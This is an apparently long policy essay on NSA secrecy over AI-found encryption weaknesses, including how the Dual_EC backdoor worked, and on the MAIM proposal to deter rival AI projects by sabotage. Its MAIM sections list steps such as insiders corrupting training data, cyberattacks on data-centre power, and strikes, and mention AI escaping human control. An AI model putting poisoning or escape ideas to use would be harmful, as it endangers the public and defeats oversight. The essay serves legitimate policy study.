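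The NSA has a dual mission to secure American systems and spy on the rest of the world, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet the NSA spies shaping the future* (2022). It has long advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US encryption standards. Because the NSA employs some of the best codebreakers in the world, its advice both carries weight and arouses suspicion.

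The worst known abuse of that position involved Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers for secret encryption keys, which NIST made a standard in 2006. It relied on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, so a point can be multiplied by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. This is easy, but it is very hard to work out the number from the original point and the result.

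The generator kept a secret number *s*. It multiplied Q by *s* to produce its output, and P by *s* to produce the next secret number. If whoever chose the points had made sure that P = *e*Q and had kept *e* secret, they could multiply an output point *s*Q by *e* to get *s*P, which gave them the next secret number and so all later output. The generator dropped 16 bits of each output, so they would also have to try 65,536 possibilities, which is little work for a computer.

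Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, though they could not tell whether anyone knew *e*. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had created the flawed generator and pushed it into the standard. Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in a widely used product. RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products. NIST withdrew the standard in 2014.

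The American company Juniper used Dual_EC in its firewalls, with its own choice of the point Q. In 2012, intruders secretly replaced that point, which let them decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper discovered the change in 2015, and Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders had ties to the Chinese government.

In 2015 the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 to bar NIST from consulting the NSA or the CIA in order to alter encryption standards, but negotiators removed the ban from the final bill. The ban's sponsor, the Republican Thomas Massie, said in December 2026 that AI would inevitably find the NSA's secret backdoors, if it had not already.

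Some cryptographers also suspected an older standard, adopted in 2000, for which the NSA supplied several elliptic curves without explaining how it chose them. The NSA had made each curve by scrambling a starting number, called a seed. Critics feared that it had tried a vast number of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness only it knew about. Nobody has publicly shown that the curves have such a weakness, and the NSA could have prevented years of suspicion by explaining its method at the time.

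### The argument for secrecy

A thief who copies a method for breaking encryption gets its full value at once. Unlike a stolen AI model, the method may fit into a few pages and need no special chips. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work to break encryption. The fear is reasonable, since a capable state could reportedly overcome the defences of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

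Secrecy also allows time to replace vulnerable encryption. When researchers find a software flaw, they often give the maker about three months to fix it before they publish. But replacing the internet's encryption takes years, and publishing a working attack in the meantime would help criminals as well as states.

These points support keeping a finding secret more than they support a pause. One advantage of a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. But the mathematical weakness exists whether or not American companies look for it, and if these companies stop looking, defenders will not know how much time they have.

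Secrecy about the weaknesses harms defenders less than usual, because the remedy is clear without the details. The companies have said that the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses, and both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies did not identify the affected encryption or set a timetable. Other organisations cannot replace everything so quickly, and they would benefit from knowing which methods to replace first.

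### Others can find the same mathematics

The main objection is that secrecy may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses independently, so a third developer could plausibly find them too, although the two companies have not said whether they found the same ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, which would put them at the level of last summer's American models in early 2027. They might take longer in cryptography, particularly if the attack needs a lot of compute.

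Chinese models have already helped find flaws in proposed encryption standards. China opened an international contest for new standards in 2025 and published 119 proposals in September 2026. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China collected 556 security findings from the first two months of testing. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that the researchers credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 of these, 25 of them critical, and that a model from the start-up Z.AI contributed to 56. Some of the flaws were in the proposals' software and none affected encryption in wide use, so this work is closer to the attack on HAWK than to what the American companies are hiding. Still, it shows that Chinese researchers are using AI for the same kind of search.

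Secrecy would also shut out many of the people best able to help. Two Belgians designed AES, and mostly European teams designed the main post-quantum standards. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for a US post-quantum standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If NIST had relied only on Americans with security clearances, it might not have learned of the flaw in time.

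Outside experts matter more when an AI discovers an attack. Claude Mythos Preview took a week to devise its attack on AES, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that if an attack recovers real keys, anyone can check it by running the code. For a subtler attack, a computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what its authors think it does.

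Anthropic handled its quantum findings in November more openly. According to Knodel (2026) in *How to Respond Not if but When*, the company showed them privately to several cryptographers before publishing them, and a panel of outside experts found no practical break in the new standards. Rumours still spread in the days before publication. No independent panel has publicly assessed the findings that remain secret. Whitehouse's confirmation adds some weight, but he works for a close partner of the NSA.

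### How long earlier secrets lasted

Some secret discoveries in cryptography have stayed unknown to the public much longer than others. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British spy agency GCHQ, invented the public-key method now called RSA. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rediscovered it in 1977 and published it, while GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. By 1974, IBM researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They kept it secret after talking to the NSA, and it did not appear in the open literature until about 1990.

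The second secret helped protect the public for a while. IBM used it to strengthen DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, at a time when critics suspected the NSA of weakening the design. The NSA's two missions affected DES in opposite ways, because the agency also supported a short key. In 1998 a privacy group built a machine that broke DES in 56 hours by trying keys.

From the late 1970s the NSA tried to restrain academic researchers. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineers' association that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms-export law. At a conference that autumn, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work himself, because the university's lawyers thought he could withstand a prosecution better than they could. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but lifted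 it within months, following protests. The NSA then settled for asking researchers to show it their papers voluntarily.

During the 1990s the US government limited exports of strong encryption, until court challenges and pressure from business led it to drop most of the limits in 2000. The policy was still harming American security in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the weak keys once meant for foreign customers, which let attackers break into some supposedly secure connections.

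The NSA has more influence over this research in 2026 than it had in the 1970s, when the researchers were academics who wanted to publish and could appeal to the courts and the press. The new findings belong to a few companies that have their own reasons to keep them secret and want the government's help against foreign spies. These companies may agree to secrecy if the NSA asks, whereas a secrecy order against the academics failed.

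The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for keeping strategic research secret. Secrecy probably helped against Germany. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result for graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

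Secrecy did not keep the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. A month before the test, American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use Fuchs's information, whereas someone who steals a mathematical method may need only computers.

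### The NSA's reported review of unreleased models

According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it, and argues that no other federal agency has the staff and skill to test the strongest models.

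The NSA is well placed to judge whether a model can break codes. But if the agency delays a model in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it wants to protect the public or to use the model first. Dual_EC is a reason to consider that it wants to use the model first. A public decision, even without the technical details, would at least let Congress and the companies' customers ask about it.

Foreign governments have another reason to worry, because their own defenders want these models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, uses its models to help selected organisations find software flaws. The founding partners named by ITWeb are all American, but the programme later grew to around 200 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. If the NSA can delay a model, allies' access to it will depend on Washington as well as Anthropic.

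### What a rival may read into silence

Secrecy can reveal that something important is happening. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American and British journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission and found that the leading scientists in the field had stopped publishing. He wrote to Stalin that this silence was a sign of intensive secret work and urged him to start a Soviet bomb project.

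In December 2026 the United States announced that it had a secret, and people with money at stake began to guess what it was. The investor Nic Carter suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to break today's public-key encryption, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). He also suggested that the NSA might instead be worried about Anthropic's published results, but the companies later ruled that out. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low the day after the warning.

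A Chinese analyst would have to make a similar guess. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% estimate that the United States can already break some encryption that China uses. The statement that there is no immediate and widespread threat should barely change that estimate, because American officials would probably have issued it either way. An urgent order to replace encryption on military networks is more informative. If the analyst thinks such an order is three times as likely when a practical attack exists as when none does, the estimate rises to 43%.

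The reported pause would not reassure the analyst either. One would expect to see small teams working closely with the NSA whether the companies had stopped dangerous research or the agency had turned that research into a codebreaking programme. American officials could hardly prove which had happened without describing the findings. A cautious Chinese government would therefore speed up its own search for weaknesses, forbid its researchers to publish what they found, and try harder to break into Anthropic and OpenAI. If it thought it was losing to a hidden American project, it might also consider sabotage.

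The United States could reduce that suspicion by publishing the weaknesses once most systems had moved to the new encryption. Outsiders could then judge what the NSA had been able to do with them in the meantime. In their statement, OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date for publishing the weaknesses.

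## Proposals to deter a rival by sabotaging its AI project

A government that believes it is losing to a hidden AI project might try to disrupt it. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on that possibility, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang at the time headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

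### How MAIM is meant to work

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a state with sole control of such a system could overpower everyone else, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use the system peacefully. Replying to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that a developer might lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

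The proposal describes a series of increasingly severe steps that a worried state could take:

1. It spies on the rival's project to learn how far it has got.
2. It sabotages the project covertly. An insider or a hacker might corrupt the training data, for example, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. It attacks openly by cyber means, going after a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
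4. It destroys data centres with missiles or bombs.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM relies on the threat to stop a project before it is finished, rather than on the threat of punishment after an attack, as MAD does. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that MAIM already describes the strategic situation, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, because the major powers have the motive and the means to disrupt each other's AI development.

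They also want governments to make the situation less dangerous, and Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, groups their recommendations into four areas. Rivals should talk to each other and verify what they are told, monitor each other's projects, develop effective methods of sabotage, and build data centres in remote places where an attack would not kill civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should discuss in advance which developments would provoke which response, and should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that the protection alarms a rival.

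Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the proposal does not clearly separate a forecast from a recommendation. As a forecast, it is partly right. Intelligence agencies already spy on AI companies, and Volt Typhoon's hackers seem to have sought the kind of access to American utilities needed to attack a data centre's power supply. But governments still regard training a large model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their comparison also shows how much official attitudes would have to change, since it took the destruction of two cities to persuade governments of what nuclear weapons could do.

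It is also uncertain whether a lead in AI would bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney note that AI progress has so far been gradual enough for China to stay within months of the United States. A state that fell behind might steal the leader's model weights, and it could protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate regardless of what the leader's AI could do. An unsigned comment under their article replies that the outcome depends on the size of the gap, and that a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability if AI research sped up greatly. The comment also suggests that stealing weights could count as "maiming" because it closes the gap. Under the definitions used here, the theft would be espionage, and it would be a much less dangerous way to stop a rival from pulling ahead than bombing its data centres.

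Under MAIM, a government's decision to attack a rival's AI project would depend on whether it believed the project could let the rival dominate it, whether or not it was right.

### Seeing how close a rival is

A state cannot stop a project at the right moment unless it knows roughly how far along the project is. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks this requirement is MAIM's main weakness.

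Chips and data centres are the easiest things to observe, but they are a poor guide to progress because better algorithms or training methods can make up for a lack of hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less infrastructure than American models. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it in time. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, many at several sites, so even a large intelligence service would struggle to follow them all. Arnold thinks China probably has the easier task, because American companies guard their secrets badly and China's government faces fewer limits on hunting spies at home. The United States' one advantage is that Chinese companies publish many of their models.

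A state may miss a real breakthrough or see one that isn't there. Arnold gives the example of American analysts who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival makes a dash for dominance in 2% of years, and a monitoring system detects 90% of these dashes but also raises an alarm in 5% of the other years. When the alarm sounds, there is a 27% chance that the dash is real. A leader who thought that being dominated would be ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack would still attack, because any chance above 10% would justify it. Nearly three-quarters of these attacks would be responses to false alarms, even though the leader had reasoned correctly from those beliefs.

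Fear that a rival will act on a false alarm could also lead a state to attack. Arnold describes a spiral in which each state expects to be attacked by the other once it looks close to superintelligence, and so has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say the problem arises in any race to superintelligence, not from MAIM in particular. They think MAIM would reduce the problem by giving states a reason to accept inspections and location checks on chips. They are right that rivals would fear each other's AI projects without MAIM. But a policy of preparing sabotage makes it easier to act on a mistaken fear, and the inspections do not exist yet. Until they do, each state would have to rely on spies, whom the other side would suspect of stealing its methods.

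### Choosing a threshold

AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack to serve as a clear line for deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state advances by steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a threshold. They would draw it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own. Such a recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and it is when people would have the least control over the result. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving a rival no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if those projections prove wrong.

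A state would find it difficult to tell whether a rival had crossed this line. A company in which AI agents did 95% of the research and a few people approved the experiments would not meet the definition, though it might advance almost as fast as one that did, and the two companies' data centres would look the same from outside. A limit on the number of chips would be much easier to check, but a state would learn less about the danger from checking it, because the same chips can run a recursion or answer customers' questions.

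Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the US power grid. Laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour.

Both examples offer limited reassurance. Nobody knows whether the American threat has protected the grid, since no rival has had a strong reason to attack it in peacetime, and China's apparent preparations suggest that it still sees an attack as an option. Courts decide what "reasonable" means when two people disagree, but no court could settle such a dispute between the United States and China before one of them attacked. Ambiguity works best when a state can easily avoid the forbidden act, but an AI company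 trying to stay ahead of its competitors will automate as much of its research as it can, so its normal work would bring it closer to the threshold every month.

### How much time an attack would gain

Stuxnet delayed Iran's enrichment programme by at most two years, and possibly not at all. The delay from sabotaging an AI project would depend heavily on whether the victim could replace its chips.

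Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year until an attack destroys some or all of them. Suppose also that the country has buildings and electricity ready for the new chips. The table uses invented numbers to show how long the country would take to return to the stock it had on the day of the attack.

| New chips arriving after the attack | Half the stock destroyed | The whole stock destroyed |
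|---|---|---|
| As many as planned | 7 months | 12 months |
| Half as many | 12 months | 19 months |
| A tenth as many | 31 months | 42 months |

Destroying every chip but leaving new deliveries intact would delay a rival by a year, while destroying only half and then cutting deliveries to a tenth would delay it by more than two and a half years. Repairs to buildings and power lines would add to these delays, but progress in research would shorten them. If better methods reduced the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds a year, a country that lost all its chips but kept its deliveries could train its planned model after about seven months.

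Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The United States already limits China's supply through export controls. China could disrupt the American supply most by stopping shipments from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, but that would risk the war that sabotage is supposed to avoid.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a determined state could also make its project harder to hit by spreading training over many sites, moving it after an attack or putting it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. This is a good answer for the next few years, but it becomes weaker if developers learn to train powerful models with less equipment or over ordinary long-distance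 connections.

MAIM's supporters hope to delay a dangerous project for some years, until governments can agree on limits that they can verify. A delay of a year or two might be enough if the two governments were already negotiating, but a government whose data centres had just been bombed would be unlikely to start talks.

### Would the threat make anyone stop?

Even a credible threat of sabotage may not deter a state. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well pursue the project.

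A simple calculation shows how likely sabotage must be to succeed if it is to deter a state. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to the state that builds it, and giving up is worth 0. If failure means losing only what the state has already spent, say 1, going ahead is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 91% chance of success. If failure also brings sanctions or a bombed power grid, for a total loss of 10, that threshold falls to 50%. A threat of sabotage therefore deters much better if the rival also threatens to punish the state for pursuing the project, but this makes the threat more dangerous to carry out.

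Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could still be useful if a state went ahead. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. It might avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, if it knew these were the most likely to provoke an attack. And if it ignored repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions were hostile. The first two points are convincing, but the third is less so because a state that fears attack will also protect its project and refuse inspections.

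The threat of sabotage may not be credible, because carrying it out could be too dangerous. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some very damaging non-nuclear attacks, and Wildeford and Delaney take this to include a serious cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same description to the pursuit of superintelligence, and regard the sabotage as self-defence. Each government would probably describe its own actions as defensive, and each would have evidence for that claim, as the security dilemma predicts.

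Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is reasonable but not encouraging. Covert sabotage of that programme was followed by an agreement that lasted three years and then by two wars. Unlike China, which has hundreds of nuclear weapons, Iran had none with which to respond.

### The trouble with secret sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney list attribution as one advantage nuclear deterrence has over MAIM. A country under nuclear attack would know whom to strike back at, while the victim of a cyberattack may never find out who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever causes the failure.

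Sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival realises it was attacked. If a hacker subtly corrupts the training data and the model disappoints, its developers may blame their own mistakes and try again, in which case the attacker has gained some time but has not deterred them. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early acts of sabotage to communicate "rising discomfort" and to show that a line has been crossed. For that, the victim must know that it was attacked, have a good idea of who did it, and understand which of its activities provoked the attack.

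Covert sabotage therefore conflicts with MAIM's other aims. The more carefully an attacker hides, the longer the sabotage is likely to work and the less the victim learns from it. An attacker could privately admit what it had done, much as some Americans thought a Chinese diplomat did at Geneva in 2024, but the victim might misunderstand a hint or leak it.

A victim that discovers sabotage but cannot identify the culprit may blame the wrong country, for instance China for a Russian attack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' work.

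### Should states leave their projects exposed?

MAIM works only while each side can damage the other's projects, so its supporters want governments to be careful about how they protect their data centres. They also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, which requires much better security than AI companies have now. These aims conflict in practice because many measures that keep out criminals, such as isolated networks and close checks on staff, would also make it harder for a state to spy on or sabotage a project. If Anthropic strengthens its defences during the training pause it announced in November 2026, Chinese analysts could see this as either a sensible precaution or the start of a protected rush to build superintelligence.

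Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite policy, in which the United States could protect its AI projects as well as possible, conceal how advanced they were, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements on thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily protected race would invite panic. Their concern is reasonable, because a rival that could neither see the project nor stop it later would have a strong reason to attack early.

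*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a more defensive approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. Mueller also co-wrote the earlier RAND criticism of MAIM. Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Its aim would be to get through the transition safely whichever way it went, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

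Such resilience would make an attack less rewarding, since a country with many data centres and spare parts would recover quickly. Better defences against AI-enabled weapons would reduce the fear of being in second place, which motivates MAIM. The strategy offers less help if a state could gain an overwhelming advantage from superintelligence, or if a developer lost control of its system. A rival may also be unable to tell whether a country is making its AI industry resilient so that it can survive an attack or ignore the rival's objections.

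### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Iranian missiles took some American military capabilities offline, and concludes that such attacks can be fairly effective at neutralising AI systems.

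The strikes showed that a regional power can hit large commercial data centres owned by one of the world's richest companies. Cloud providers usually want to be close to their customers, so the strikes also support the advice to build data centres far from cities.

Iran's strikes on data centres are much weaker evidence about the final steps of MAIM. Iran attacked buildings a few hundred kilometres away, in a war that had already begun, and the buildings served ordinary cloud customers. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas would need missiles or aircraft that could cross an ocean. American officers who saw the missiles coming would have minutes to decide how to respond, and could not be sure that the warheads were conventional. The Iranian strikes also did not test whether the threat of an attack can make a government give up an AI project, because Iran was not trying to stop one.

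### What an American think tank proposed

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on 27 August 2026, brought the idea of attacking Chinese data centres to a wide audience in the United States and China. CNAS is a Washington think tank that often advises the US government. The report's author, Jacob Stokes, works there and previously worked on national security in the Obama White House.

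Stokes supposes, without predicting, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers what the United States and China might do in four situations: when both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to succeed, when only one has it, and when both have it. Stokes adds that these situations may be hard to tell apart if nobody knows exactly when AGI has emerged.

Much of CNAS's argument would make an attack on China harder to justify. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military strength at an acceptable cost, and might fail. It also finds that AGI matters less to Chinese AI developers than to those in Silicon Valley, although Beijing is giving AGI more attention.

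Even so, Stokes wants Washington to be ready for an unexpected Chinese breakthrough. The nine recommendations include running an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes argues that China's own record of theft would justify this, but says that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to steal technology. Stokes also recommends better ways to track progress in AI, and diplomatic talks with China that cover AGI.

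The report treats force as the last of several options. In passages quoted by TechRadar, it suggests sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and calls missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous choice. MAIM has a similar series of steps, but Hendrycks and his co-authors want to prevent either country from gaining sole control of superintelligence, whereas Stokes asks how the United States could avoid being beaten to AGI and how it could catch up. China would have little reason to see sabotage for Stokes's purpose as part of a mutual arrangement.

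The press made the report sound more aggressive than it was. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is roughly fair, since Stokes did want the option studied. TechRadar's headline presented the option as advice to bomb China. TechRadar also reported that Stokes considered AGI inevitable, although the report expressly avoids judging whether AGI will emerge.

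### How the report was read in China

The Global Times responded with an angry commentary that called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said the United States had moved from containing Chinese technology through rules to fantasising about war. The newspaper argued that no country's digital infrastructure is safe if one country can label another's supercomputers, chip factories or power grids a strategic threat, and it called for open international cooperation on AI.

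Sabotaging a data centre could seriously harm civilians, because the same site may train a frontier model, run a hospital's records and process online payments. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to learn to distinguish dangerous AI projects from acceptable uses, so that they do not attack data centres that only serve consumers. Arnold doubts that either government would make that distinction accurately and in time.

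Other parts of the commentary are less fair. The Global Times quotes Stokes as saying the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and treats this as an admission that the report was written to influence policy. Stokes was describing, at an online event, how officials had learned to think about nuclear weapons, and suggesting that they could approach AI the same way. The commentary omits the report's doubts about AGI and dominance, and its recommendation to talk to China. It also accuses Stokes of considering a "preemptive strike", which is an attack on an enemy that is about to attack. Stokes discussed preventive strikes, which would come before China had AGI and are harder to defend in law.

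Another Chinese-language article, 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), was more careful about the report's status. The article, published by a news site for Chinese readers in Canada, said that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but that publicly discussing such attacks poisons the atmosphere. The headline's opening words, "extremely reckless", came from William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, who had warned that the strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers.

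The Global Times did not accept that a think tank could be separated from the government. It noted that Kurt Campbell, one of CNAS's founders, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House, and that Stokes had worked there too. It argued that the report's ideas could enter official policy in the same way. Many American analysts read Chinese military journals in a similar way, looking for the intentions of a government that seldom states them. This is sensible because officials do take ideas from think tanks. But it gives most weight to the most alarming passages, and a report that considers an attack to explain its dangers may look much like one that recommends it.

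The Chinese commentary showed no sign of restraint. It promised that China would not let the plan succeed, which suggests better protection for data centres and perhaps preparations to retaliate. MAIM's supporters could still say that some alarm is useful, because a threat deters only if the target knows about it. The Global Times does not speak for every part of the Chinese government, and officials may have drawn other conclusions in private. The report also gave Chinese officials a reason to question American motives while the two governments were preparing for talks on AI in September, following a meeting between Trump and Xi in May.

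### Chinese fears about losing control

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes more capable by improving itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

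The essay supports Hendrycks and Khoja's assumption, in their case for MAIM, that Chinese analysts will be as aware of the dangers of advanced AI as American ones. Critics had doubted that governments would take those dangers seriously enough to act. The party showed that it is at least willing to have its officials think about such a warning when it printed one in its main theoretical journal.

A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to stop a reckless rival, but it has an equally good reason to seek an agreement and slow its own developers. The essay, which appeared in a discussion of international governance, therefore does not establish that China would sabotage an American project. An American reader who already expected sabotage could still find a motive for it in the essay, just as the Global Times found a plan for war in the CNAS report.

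### Rehearsing an AGI crisis

The exercise that Stokes recommends would resemble those in RAND's existing "Day After AGI" series. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on several sessions of one exercise in the series, built around a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign of larger changes to come from AI. Someone playing the national security adviser leads them in working out what the crisis means for the United States.

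Exercises like this can show officials, before a real crisis, which questions they are not prepared to answer. In a crisis over a suspected Chinese breakthrough, they would need to know what evidence would justify sabotage, who could authorise it and how long they could wait for better intelligence.

A meeting of American advisers is less useful for showing whether a threat would deter China, because the uncertainty is about how China would respond. A war game designed to test MAIM would need a second team to play the Chinese leadership, and each team would need incomplete and sometimes false information about the other's progress. The designers could then vary whether sabotage was secret, anonymous or openly admitted, and see which kind made the other team stop, hide its project or strike back.
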